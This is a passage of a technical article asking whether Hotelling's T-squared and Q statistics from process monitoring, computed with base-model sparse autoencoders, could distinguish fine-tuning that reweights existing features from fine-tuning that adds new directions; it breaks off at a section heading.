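# Process-monitoring statistics for detecting what fine-tuning changed inside a model

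## The question and the background it needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a working language model, called the base model, usually on a small dataset chosen for a purpose such as teaching it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The result is called the fine-tuned model. People who download a published fine-tuned model can often get the base model too, but not the fine-tuning data. *Watch the Weights* (2025), a paper on monitoring fine-tuned models, starts from this situation.

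The recipient wants to know what the training changed inside the model. It may have only re-used concepts the base model already represented, so that they now come up more often, more strongly or in different places, or it may have added something the base model did not represent at all. The difference matters because researchers build many of their tools for looking inside models using base models. If fine-tuning adds something those tools can't detect, an audit can find no problems and still miss the change that mattered. Prasanth K (2026) warns of such incomplete safety audits in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*.

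Process engineers face a similar problem when they monitor a chemical plant with dozens of sensors. They summarize the readings in two numbers. Hotelling's T-squared rises when the readings show an unusual amount of a familiar pattern, and the Q statistic rises when the readings don't fit the familiar patterns. The resemblance is close enough to ask whether these statistics could also detect what fine-tuning changed inside a model, a question that requires some background from both fields.

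### Activations and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 42 layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of 3,584 numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an activation halfway up the stack contains the combined results of the earlier layers' processing of that token and its context. A document of 1,000 tokens produces 42,000 activations. If the base and fine-tuned models run on identical tokens, each activation in one model can be compared directly with the activation at the same token and layer in the other.

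Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a smaller Google model, four separate times, once each for logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Gemma 3 1B had already gone through instruction training, so "base" here only means the model before Chopra's fine-tuning. Chopra compared activations before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was at least 0.96 in all three layers measured.

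Chopra interprets a cosine of 0.96 as meaning that the two vectors are nearly identical, which seems generous. The angle between them is about 16 degrees, and if they have equal length, their difference is 28% as long as either one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much cheaper. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

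Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than the matrix's dimensions. A 3,584 by 3,584 matrix has 12.8 million entries, while a rank-4 correction to it has only 28,672 parameters. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B, adjusting between 0.048% and 0.387% of the total parameter count.

A rank-4 adapter can add at most four new directions to the output of one matrix, since $BAx$ always lies in the space that the columns of $B$ span. But Prasanth K's adapters modify four matrices in each of 42 layers, and later layers transform the result nonlinearly, so the change in a middle layer can span many more than four directions. How many it does span is less clear. Prasanth K takes the fact that the change varies along all 3,584 coordinates as a sign that it is not low-dimensional, but a change along a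 single direction would also do this if that direction had a nonzero entry in every coordinate.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything readable. A common working assumption is that models store concepts as directions in activation space, and that they pack in more directions than there are dimensions by using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

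$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a score for every dictionary entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those scores to zero. The resulting feature activations, $f(x)$, measure how strongly each feature fires on this token. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, scaled to length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds up the results and a constant $b_{dec}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The residual, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to reconstruct.

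*Gemma Scope* is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It has dictionaries of 16,384 features for all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 4.6 features per activation dimension, and dictionaries of roughly a million features for a few layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. No single size is correct, so whether a concept has its own feature depends partly on which dictionary the auditor uses.

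SAEs differ in which scores $\sigma$ keeps. The TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $K$ highest scores and zeroes the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought the JumpReLU rule to language-model SAEs. This rule gives each feature a learned threshold, keeps any score above it unchanged and zeroes the rest. Suppose four features score 5.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3. TopK with $K = 2$ keeps 5.0 and 2.1, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.0 also keeps 1.9. On Gemma-2-9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK for the same average number of active features.

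An unusual activation can switch on more features than normal in a JumpReLU SAE. A TopK SAE can't have more than $K$ active features, so the deviation has to appear in which features fire, how strongly they fire, or the residual. The same fine-tuned model's deviation could therefore be split differently between T-squared and Q depending on the kind of SAE, though this is inferred from the two activation rules rather than measured.

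The usual summary of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. The numerator is the average squared length of the residual, so FVU is an averaged and rescaled version of the Q statistic.

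Real SAEs have an FVU noticeably above zero. *CANARY* (2026), a method for detecting contaminated fine-tuning data, uses base-model SAEs that explain 74% to 88% of the activations' squared length. This measure doesn't subtract the average activation, so it makes the fit look somewhat better than FVU would. The SAEs therefore miss 12% to 26% of the squared length even before fine-tuning. Chopra's cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a change whose squared length is about 8% of the activation's. These are different models and the comparison is rough, but the entire effect of fine-tuning may well be smaller than the SAE's ordinary error.

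An SAE can bring out changes that are hard to see in the raw vectors. Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE with 262,144 features, trained on the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on logical inference, the cosine similarity in the deepest of the three layers was 0.960 for the raw activations but 0.557 for the feature activations. Some of that drop probably comes from the SAE's thresholds. When a small change pushes a JumpReLU feature just past its threshold, its activation jumps from zero to well above zero, so feature activations exaggerate small changes as well as revealing real ones.

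### Learning what is normal

*Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003) defines statistical process control as comparing what a process is doing today with what it did before. It has two phases, which *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. In Phase I, engineers collect data from the running process, remove stretches with identifiable faults, and fit a model of the variation that remains. In Phase II, they compare new data with that model, and an alarm goes off when a statistic passes its control limit. *VSCOUT* (2026) calls these phases retrospective analysis and online monitoring, and notes that Phase I data rarely come with labels marking the bad stretches.

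A current example is *OperAItor* (2026), a system of AI agents for running chemical plants. Its monitor uses 42 signals, made up of 34 measurements such as temperatures and pressures and the outputs of eight controllers. Phase I consists of 3,040 samples, taken 30 seconds apart, from simulated normal operation. The monitor fits a principal component analysis to find the directions in which the signals vary together. T-squared measures variation along the retained directions, and Q measures the remaining variation. Each statistic has its own limit, set so that about 99% of normal samples fall below it. The normal data include steady running at 70% and 85% of full throughput. Without those runs, the monitor might have flagged normal operation at reduced load as a fault.

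*Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (Centofanti, 2025) adds a precaution by fitting the model on one part of the normal data and setting the limits on another. Its ferry example uses 104 voyages to fit the model and 40 to set the limits, then applies the monitor to 50 new voyages. A voyage is flagged if either statistic exceeds its limit.

Jones-Farmer and colleagues quote Walter Shewhart, the inventor of the control chart, as saying that choosing the normal data is usually the hardest task. It is no easier for language models, because almost any fine-tuning, harmless or not, moves the activations. Limits learned from the base model alone would therefore probably raise an alarm for every fine-tuned model. The alternative is a benign reference set, a collection of harmless fine-tuned models used to estimate how much movement is ordinary.

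### The hypothesis, and whether anyone has tried it

In industry, according to *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), T-squared tracks variation within known operating behaviour, while Q flags new events that break the correlations the model has learned. For example, if two thermometers on the same pipe both read far too high, T-squared rises, because the readings are extreme but still move together. If one reading climbs while the other falls, Q rises, because the usual correlation between them has broken.

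The proposed correspondence replaces the principal components with a base-model SAE. Reweighting is fine-tuning that changes when or how strongly existing features fire. It should push feature activations to unusual values while the SAE still reconstructs the model's activations about as well as before, so T-squared should rise and Q should not. A new direction is one that the fine-tuned model uses and the base model did not. The SAE's dictionary has no entry for it, so it should end up in the residual and raise Q.

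This hypothesis could fail if the base model already used a direction that the SAE never learned. Fine-tuning could then amplify that direction, which would raise Q even though no new direction has appeared.

Lieberum and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, when they applied base-model SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. FVU worsened more than the model's predictions did. To explain this result, they speculated that fine-tuning consists of "re-weighting" old features and learning some new, chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token but still count towards FVU. They did not set any limits. Researchers still disagree about how much of fine-tuning is re-use. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier online research update, had already addressed this question with SAEs for Mistral-7B.

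Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study that applies both statistics, with control limits, to a fine-tuned language model. Someone may have done this under other names or without publishing it. Closely related work does exist.

The closest in form is the "energy score" of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

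The left-hand term is Q divided by $s$, the SAE's median error on its training data. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations $z_i$, weighting each by its rarity, where $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ fires. A feature that fires on 1% of examples gets a weight of about 4.6, and one that fires on half of them gets zero. Unlike T-squared, which scales by variance, this term measures how surprising the active features are. On a small model trained on children's stories, the average score rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half the words contained a typo. Suresh and colleagues also give two ways of setting a threshold. But their method judges different texts using a fixed model, whereas an audit of fine-tuning would compare models on the same text. Adding the two terms together also loses the distinction between them, which the hypothesis depends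 on.

Other work makes a similar distinction, or examines fine-tuned models, without the rest of the method. *Least but not Last* (2026) projects a fine-tuned layer's outputs onto the principal directions of the original layer's outputs, then separates changes in the size of each component from changes in direction. It does this to compare ways of fine-tuning that cause less forgetting, not to raise alarms. *CANARY* judges fine-tuned models with a base-model SAE, but it computes its score from shifts in feature activations and uses reconstruction error only to check that the SAE is sound. *Watch the Weights* uses no SAE and takes its directions from the difference between the weights of the base and fine-tuned models.

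Among studies of fine-tuning, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to process monitoring. It uses base-model SAEs to measure FVU in six base models and their chat versions, and paired activations to check how far the two versions activate the same features. Both statistics can be built from these measurements. But the study had no benign reference set or control limits, so its figures show how much changed but not how much change would be abnormal.

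## Hotelling's T-squared and the Q statistic in process monitoring

The simplest way to monitor a plant, giving each sensor its own chart and raising an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range, can miss problems that are visible only when measurements are plotted together. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) gives an example in which two measures of product quality normally move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. A customer complains about a lot that looks ordinary on both charts, although the same customer was happy with lots much further from target. When the two measures are plotted against each other, the bad lot lies clearly outside the ellipse that contains 99% of normal production.

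The usual remedy is a measure of distance that accounts for the correlations. It goes back to Harold Hotelling, who illustrated it in 1947 with the air testing of bombsights. If $x$ is a reading with the average subtracted, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of normal readings, Hotelling's statistic is $x^\top S^{-1} x$. Every point on the ellipse has the same value, and points outside it have higher values. The statistic works well for two measures of quality but badly for hundreds of correlated sensors. Splitting the reading into two parts helps explain why.

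### Splitting a reading

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts with a set of normal readings from $n$ sensors. Engineers usually subtract each sensor's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that a pressure in bars and a temperature in kelvins count equally. PCA then finds the direction in which the readings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on until there are $n$ directions. These principal components are the eigenvectors of $S$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$.

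The engineer keeps the first $l$ components and makes them the columns of a matrix $P$. For a new reading $x$, the scores $t = P^\top x$ measure how far the reading extends along each retained component. Multiplying the scores by $P$ turns them back into sensor values, which gives the modelled part of the reading. Whatever is left over is the residual:

$$x = \underbrace{PP^\top x}_{\hat{x}} + \underbrace{(I - PP^\top)x}_{x - \hat{x}}$$

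With three sensors and two retained components, $\hat{x}$ is the point on a plane directly below $x$, and the residual is the perpendicular line joining them. The same geometry holds for any number of sensors. The retained components have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so $P^\top P = I$, and therefore

$$\hat{x}^\top (x - \hat{x}) = x^\top PP^\top x - x^\top P(P^\top P)P^\top x = 0$$

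Since the two parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem applies, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the reading:

$$\|x\|^2 = \|\hat{x}\|^2 + \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Each part has its own statistic:

$$T^2 = t^\top \Lambda^{-1} t = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad Q = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_{i=l+1}^{n} t_i^2$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the retained variances, and the sum for Q runs over the scores on the discarded components. T-squared divides each squared score by its normal variance, so it measures how unusual the modelled part is. Q is the squared length of the residual, without rescaling. The two statistics therefore don't add up to $\|x\|^2$, although the squared lengths of the modelled part and the residual do.

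On normal data, T-squared averages about $l$, and Q averages the total variance of the discarded components. *OperAItor* reduces its 42 signals to 23 components, which explain 95.6% of the variance. In normal operation, its T-squared should therefore average about 23 and its Q about 1.8, which is 4.4% of 42. The alarm limits are 67.9 for T-squared and 5.07 for Q.

An engineer could also keep all the components and do without Q. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, the manual for a commercial monitoring tool, proves that T-squared then equals Hotelling's original statistic. MacGregor and Kourti explain that when many sensors are correlated, the last few components have very little variance and mostly contain noise. T-squared divides by those variances, so a deviation too small to matter can set off an alarm. If any of the variances is zero, $S$ has no inverse and the statistic doesn't exist.

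Truncating T-squared solves this problem but leaves the discarded directions unmonitored. *Control procedures for residuals associated with principal component analysis* (Jackson and Mudholkar, 1979) provides tests for these directions, one for the residual of a single reading and another for a group of readings. Both assume a known covariance matrix, but in practice engineers estimate it from Phase I data.

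### An example with two sensors

In the earlier example of two thermometers on one pipe, suppose the readings have a correlation of 0.9 and are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The first principal component, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, describes the thermometers rising and falling together and has a variance of 1.9. The second, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, describes them moving in opposite directions and has a variance of 0.1. The engineer keeps the first component and leaves the second in the residual.

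Suppose both thermometers read 3, meaning three standard deviations above average. The score is $6/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$, so T-squared is $18/1.9 = 9.47$. The residual is zero, so Q is also zero.

Now suppose one thermometer reads 1 and the other −1. Their shared movement is zero, so T-squared is zero, but Q is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$.

If normal readings follow a bell curve, the 99% limits are 6.63 for T-squared and 0.66 for Q, so the reading (3, 3) raises a T-squared alarm and (1, −1) raises a Q alarm. Separate charts for each thermometer, with 99% limits at ±2.58, would have caught (3, 3) but missed (1, −1), since each thermometer is only one standard deviation from its average. But (1, −1) is the rarer reading, because the difference between the thermometers is 4.5 of its own standard deviations from average, while the shared movement in (3, 3) is only 3.1 of its own.

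Hotelling's full statistic is 9.47 for (3, 3) and 20 for (1, −1). Its 99% limit with two components is 9.21, so it would flag both readings. But the engineer couldn't tell from it that they are abnormal in different ways, which is the main reason to keep two charts in a case this small. MacGregor and Kourti's objection about tiny variances becomes serious only when there are many discarded components of very different sizes.

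### How engineers read the two charts

A high T-squared with a normal Q suggests that the usual relations between the sensors still hold, but the plant has moved further along them than it normally does. A T-squared alarm need not mean that anything is broken. Sun and Qin, in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, give the example of a normal change in the steady-state operating point.

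MacGregor and Kourti interpret a high Q as a sign of a totally new type of event, for which the model is not valid. SAS recommends re-examining both the physical process and the model's assumptions. This seems safer, because a relation between variables can look broken either because the plant has changed or because the reference data never covered the way it is now being run.

Engineers began using the two charts together in the early 1990s. Two 1991 papers, one by Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin and the other by Wise and Ricker, set out the approach for plants that run continuously. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, extended it to products made one batch at a time, where whether a reading is normal depends on how far the batch has progressed. Their method treats the whole history of a batch as one long reading and subtracts the average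 history, so the model only has to describe departures from that average.

MacGregor and Kourti apply this method to an industrial polymerization reactor. They had data from 25 batches, with 10 process variables measured at 83 points in each. The plant also measured four properties of the finished polymer, but those results arrived several hours after production. The producer considered two batches bad. Batch 24 had an unusually low value for one property, and batch 25 had unusually high values for the other three.

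MacGregor and Kourti fitted a model with four components to the 23 good batches, then replayed the bad ones as if they were happening live. In batch 25, nearly every value of Q was above its 95% limit, and T-squared passed its limit after 15 of the 83 time points. Both statistics also left their limits early in batch 24. In a good batch shown for comparison, both stayed within their limits. An operator with these charts could have tried to correct the bad batches, or at least avoided blending them with good product, hours before the laboratory results came in.

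This is good evidence that the charts can detect trouble early, though it comes from only two bad batches, and MacGregor and Kourti call the work a feasibility study that would normally need more than 50 good batches. It is weaker evidence for the usual interpretation of the charts. MacGregor and Kourti don't identify a physical cause for either batch, so we can't check whether the high Q in batch 25 came from a new kind of event. Both statistics also eventually raised alarms in both batches, so neither batch clearly belongs to one type or the other.

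### Faults that appear in both parts

Most faults probably raise both statistics, because nothing restricts a physical fault's effects to only the retained or only the discarded components. When MacGregor and Kourti simulated a gradual buildup of deposits in one section of a polyethylene reactor, both statistics quickly rose above their limits.

Even a very simple fault can be split evenly. Suppose one of the two thermometers starts reading too high by an amount $f$, while the other stays at its average. The reading is $(f, 0)$, and half of its squared length falls in each part:

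$$T^2 = \frac{f^2/2}{1.9}, \qquad Q = \frac{f^2}{2}$$

Q passes its limit when $f$ reaches about 1.15, but T-squared doesn't pass its own until $f$ reaches 5.02. Half of any error between those sizes is inside the modelled space, but only Q raises an alarm, so the fault looks as if it is entirely outside.

The reason is that the residual normally varies so little. Its variance here is 0.1, against 1.9 for the modelled part, so a much smaller deviation stands out. With these variances, T-squared passes its limit first only if more than 95% of the shift's squared length lies in the modelled space. Alcala and Qin's *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* simulated faults in single sensors, where Q had the same kind of advantage, and Q detected 78.4% of them while T-squared detected 25.7%. Q can't replace T-squared, however, because some process and sensor faults are consistent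 with the PCA model and only T-squared can detect those, as Wang and Jiang point out in *Fault Reconstruction Approach in Principal Component Subspace*.

The boundary between T-squared and Q also depends on how many components the engineer in the thermometer example keeps. If she keeps both, the residual is always zero, so the reading (1, −1) has a Q of 0 and a T-squared of 20. The same reading then triggers the alarm on the T-squared chart instead of the Q chart.

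Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, found the same effect in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a test case. They used 16 sensors and tried models of different sizes. Four standard rules for choosing the number of components recommended 2, 3, 5 and 8. Tamura and Tsujita instead calculated which size would make each statistic most sensitive to a given fault, by comparing the size of the fault's effect with the control limit:

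| Fault | Best number of components for Q | Best number for T-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error in a flow sensor | 4 | 8 |
| Drift in a pressure sensor | 12 | 14 |
| Random noise in another pressure sensor | 13 | 14 |
| Random variation in a feed temperature | 14 | 15 |

For every fault in the table, Q works best with fewer components than T-squared does. Tamura and Tsujita attribute this to one component usually pointing in nearly the same direction as the fault. While the model leaves that component out, the fault raises Q. Adding the component moves most of the fault into the modelled space, so Q becomes much less sensitive to the fault and T-squared becomes more sensitive. They note that Himes and colleagues published results with the same pattern in 1994, using 51 sensors from the same simulated plant.

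A Q alarm is therefore hard to treat as a fact about the plant alone, because it means that something has happened outside the space this particular model retains. With 11 components, Q responded poorly to the flow sensor's error, while T-squared with 12 components detected it. Engineers might interpret the same fault as a broken relation if they used the smaller model, or as an extreme but familiar movement if they used the larger one.

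Tamura and Tsujita suggest monitoring models of every size at once if there is enough computing power. Otherwise, their method needs examples of the fault to choose a size, which is a drawback when the purpose is to detect faults nobody has seen before. Larger models can also raise more false alarms, sometimes far more than their limits were designed to allow.

### Which faults the statistics can detect

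Whether a statistic can detect a fault depends on the fault's direction and size. Sun and Qin write a faulty reading as

$$x = x^* + f\xi$$

where $x^*$ is what the sensors would have read without the fault, $\xi$ is a direction of length one, and $f$ is the size of the fault. Both statistics have the form $x^\top M x$. For Q, the matrix $M$ is $I - PP^\top$, and for T-squared it is $P\Lambda^{-1}P^\top$.

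If $M^{1/2}\xi = 0$, the fault has no effect on the statistic, however large it becomes. This happens to Q when the fault lies entirely in the modelled space, and to T-squared when it lies entirely in the residual space. In every other case, a large enough fault is certain to raise an alarm. The ordinary variation in $x^*$ might partly cancel the fault, but if $x^*$ would not have raised an alarm by itself, there is a limit to how much it can cancel. For a statistic with control limit $c$, detection is guaranteed when

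$$|f| > \frac{2\sqrt{c}}{\|M^{1/2}\xi\|}$$

For an error in one thermometer, this gives 2.30 for Q and 10.04 for T-squared, twice the earlier figures of 1.15 and 5.02, which apply when the other variation happens to be zero.

Faults too small to meet this condition often raise alarms too. Sun and Qin simulate a process with one controlled variable and one adjustable input, and build a model that leaves the controlled variable entirely in the residual, so a constant shift in that variable can't affect T-squared. Q is certain to detect a shift of 5.12 or more, but a shift of 4.56 raised an alarm in 94.3% of the faulty samples.

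The guarantee also assumes that everything apart from the fault still varies as it did in Phase I. Sun and Qin question this assumption because changing a plant's automatic controller changes how much the sensors vary. When they replaced the controller with one that held the variable steadier, Q detected the same shift in 97.7% of samples.

Researchers have also combined the two statistics into one. Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, introduced an index that divides each statistic by its control limit and adds the results:

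$$\varphi = \frac{Q}{\delta^2} + \frac{T^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\delta^2$ is the limit for Q and $\tau^2$ is the limit for T-squared. The index $\varphi$ has its own control limit. Every direction has a component in the modelled space or the residual space, so a large enough fault in any direction will raise $\varphi$ above that limit.

Applied to the two thermometers, the index gives these results:

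| Reading | T-squared | Q | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9.47 | 0 | 1.43 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| (2.9, 1.9) | 6.06 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| (0.6, −0.6) | 0 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 99% limit | 6.63 | 0.66 | 1.39 |

The combined index helps detect faults that are moderately unusual in both T-squared and Q. The reading (2.9, 1.9) is just under both separate limits but over the combined one. In contrast, (0.6, −0.6) is slightly over the Q limit but well under the combined limit, because its T-squared is zero.

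A combined index of 1.5 could come from a large shared movement, a small disagreement or both. This ambiguity matters little to an engineer who only wants to know whether to stop the plant, but it makes the index a poor choice for identifying what kind of change has occurred. When *OperAItor* simulates responses to a fault, it uses the combined index to help rank those that would leave the plant only partly recovered. It counts a response as a full recovery from a fault that the monitor has confirmed only if T-squared and Q each fall back below their own limits.

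## Computing the two statistics from a sparse autoencoder

In PCA, Q measures movement along the directions the engineer leaves out of the model. An SAE normally leaves out none, because its feature directions span the whole space. The smaller dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, for example, have 16,384 directions for 3,584 dimensions. If the decoder could use every feature at once, at any strength and with either sign, it could rebuild any activation exactly and Q would always be zero.

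The residual exists mainly because of the limit on active features. With 60 active features, each reconstruction lies in a 60-dimensional slice of the space, which the encoder selects for each token from more than $10^{170}$ possibilities. In PCA, one fixed matrix splits every reading, so an engineer can work out in advance which faults Q will miss. An SAE has no such matrix, so the same deviation may fit the features active on one token but not those active on another.

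The encoder also adds errors, because it scores all the features in a single pass and can pick the wrong ones or get their strengths wrong. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured part of this effect on SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They kept each dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a better combination with the same number of active features. FVU fell by only 3 to 5%. Most of the residual therefore seems to come from the dictionary and the sparsity limit, although a greedy search may miss the best combination.

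### A dictionary with two directions

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the base model uses two concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE follows the TopK rule and has learned both concepts, and its encoder computes their strengths exactly. Fine-tuning then adds a concept with direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Features allowed | Reconstruction | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), two known concepts | 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |
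| (0.6, 0.8), new direction | 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| (1, 1), two known concepts | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), new direction | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

With one feature allowed, the two known concepts together leave a larger residual than the new direction does, so Q ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Dividing by the activation's squared length doesn't fix this, since the values are then 0.5 and 0.36. With two features allowed, the SAE rebuilds the new direction perfectly, as 0.6 of one known concept plus 0.8 of the other, so Q is zero for both cases.

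The sign of a feature also matters because feature activations can't be negative. The vector (−1, 0) therefore has a Q of 1 at both settings, even though it lies on the same line as a known direction. A principal component along that line could reconstruct vectors pointing either way.

The problem looks worse in two dimensions than it is in 3,584, where two random directions are almost perpendicular and a random new direction has little in common with any one feature. If the dictionary's 16,384 directions were random as well, the 60 best matches could rebuild only roughly 15% of the new direction's squared length, and the rest would go into Q. But the directions that fine-tuning adds are probably not random. A new concept related to familiar ones is likely to point where many of the dictionary's directions are close together, so a few features could rebuild much more of it.

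A low Q therefore means only that some sparse combination of features comes close to the activation, not that the combination is normal. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 responded differently to artificial activations built from SAE features than to real ones, even when the artificial ones imitated statistical and geometric properties of the real combinations. T-squared tests whether a combination is unusual.

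### Three versions of T-squared

Principal component scores are uncorrelated, which leaves only one natural way to compute T-squared. SAE features are correlated and outnumber the dimensions, so definitions that agree for PCA give different answers here. Let $\mu$ be the average feature activations on reference data, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of feature $i$. Let $m$ and $S$ be the average and covariance of the reconstructions. Then

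$$T^2_{\text{full}} = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu), \qquad T^2_{\text{diag}} = \sum_i \frac{(f_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

$$T^2_{\text{rec}} = (\hat{x}-m)^\top S^{-1} (\hat{x}-m)$$

The full version accounts for which features normally fire together. The diagonal version treats each feature separately. The reconstruction version is a Mahalanobis distance, the general name for a distance that accounts for correlations, and it uses the rebuilt activation instead of the features. For the 16,384-feature dictionary, they compare as follows:

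| Version | Distinct variances and covariances to estimate | Average on normal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 134 million | 16,384 |
| Diagonal | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Reconstruction | 6.4 million | 3,584 |

The averages assume that every feature fires at least occasionally and that the matrices have inverses. This is a demanding assumption for the full version, because a single feature that never fires in the reference data leaves $\Sigma$ without an inverse. Two features that nearly always fire together make $\Sigma$ almost singular, which brings back the tiny variances that MacGregor and Kourti warned about. For a dictionary of a million features, $\Sigma$ would also need about 550 billion entries.

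The diagonal version avoids the matrix, and anomaly detectors built on SAE features already use scores of this kind, but rare features break it. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$. Its average is $pa$ and its variance is $a^2p(1-p)$, so when it fires it contributes

$$\frac{(a-pa)^2}{a^2\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens contributes about 100,000 when it fires, whether the firing is faint or strong, because the strength cancels out.

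Reweighting a common feature has a tiny effect by comparison. A feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 1 to T-squared when active, or 9 if fine-tuning doubles its strength. Even if a token had 60 active features that each normally fired on one token in 273, doubling the strength of all 60 would raise T-squared to only about 66,000. If 2,000 features each fired on one token in 100,000, about 2% of ordinary tokens would activate at least one of them. A 99% control limit would then have to be above 100,000, so the doubling would not trigger an alarm.

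Estimating the variances is also difficult. In a reference sample of 100,000 tokens, a feature this rare has a 37% chance of never firing, in which case its estimated variance is zero. An auditor could drop features that fired fewer than, say, 100 times, or set a minimum variance. The "energy score" of Suresh and colleagues avoids extremely large weights by using a logarithm, which gives the same feature a weight of only 11.5. Using the full covariance doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the same result as the diagonal version when features fire independently.

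The reconstruction version errs in the opposite direction and barely responds to a rare feature. Its covariance matrix is $S = W_{dec}\,\Sigma\,W_{dec}^\top$, so the variance along a feature's direction also includes variance from every feature that overlaps it. Suppose 60 features of strength 1 are active on an average token and their variance is spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions. A rare feature of strength 1 then adds about 60 to a statistic that averages 3,584, which is too little to notice.

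The formulas also imply that $T^2_{\text{rec}}$ cannot exceed $T^2_{\text{full}}$. The difference measures how unusual the feature pattern is in ways that don't affect the reconstruction, such as when one feature replaces another that points in the same direction. The better the SAE, the closer $\hat{x}$ is to $x$. With a perfect SAE, $T^2_{\text{rec}}$ would be Hotelling's original statistic on the raw activation, which an auditor can compute without an SAE.

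The two-direction dictionary shows what correlations add. Suppose 45% of normal tokens activate only the first feature at strength 1, 45% activate only the second, and 10% activate neither. With both features allowed, Q is zero for all of these and for the new direction. T-squared gives:

| Feature activations | Diagonal | Full |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at 1, the other at 0 | 2.04 | 1.22 |
| Both at 0 | 1.64 | 9.00 |
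| 0.6 and 0.8, the new direction | 0.59 | 2.82 |

The diagonal version scores the new direction as more normal than any normal token, because 0.6 and 0.8 are both close to the average of 0.45. The full version does better because the two features never fire together on normal tokens, but it still scores an ordinary token with neither feature as much more unusual than the new direction. Variances and covariances describe points clustered around an average, whereas SAE features are usually zero and occasionally well above it. This also complicates the control limits.

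Both feature-based versions also depend on the SAE's random initialization. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models with identical data but different random initializations. Only 44% to 68% of features had a match in the other SAE, defined as a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two auditors with equally good SAEs could therefore get different values of T-squared for the same fine-tuned model. The reconstruction version should vary less, since research that Delisle and Tan cite found that the subspaces the features span largely recur even when individual features don't.

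### Three versions of Q

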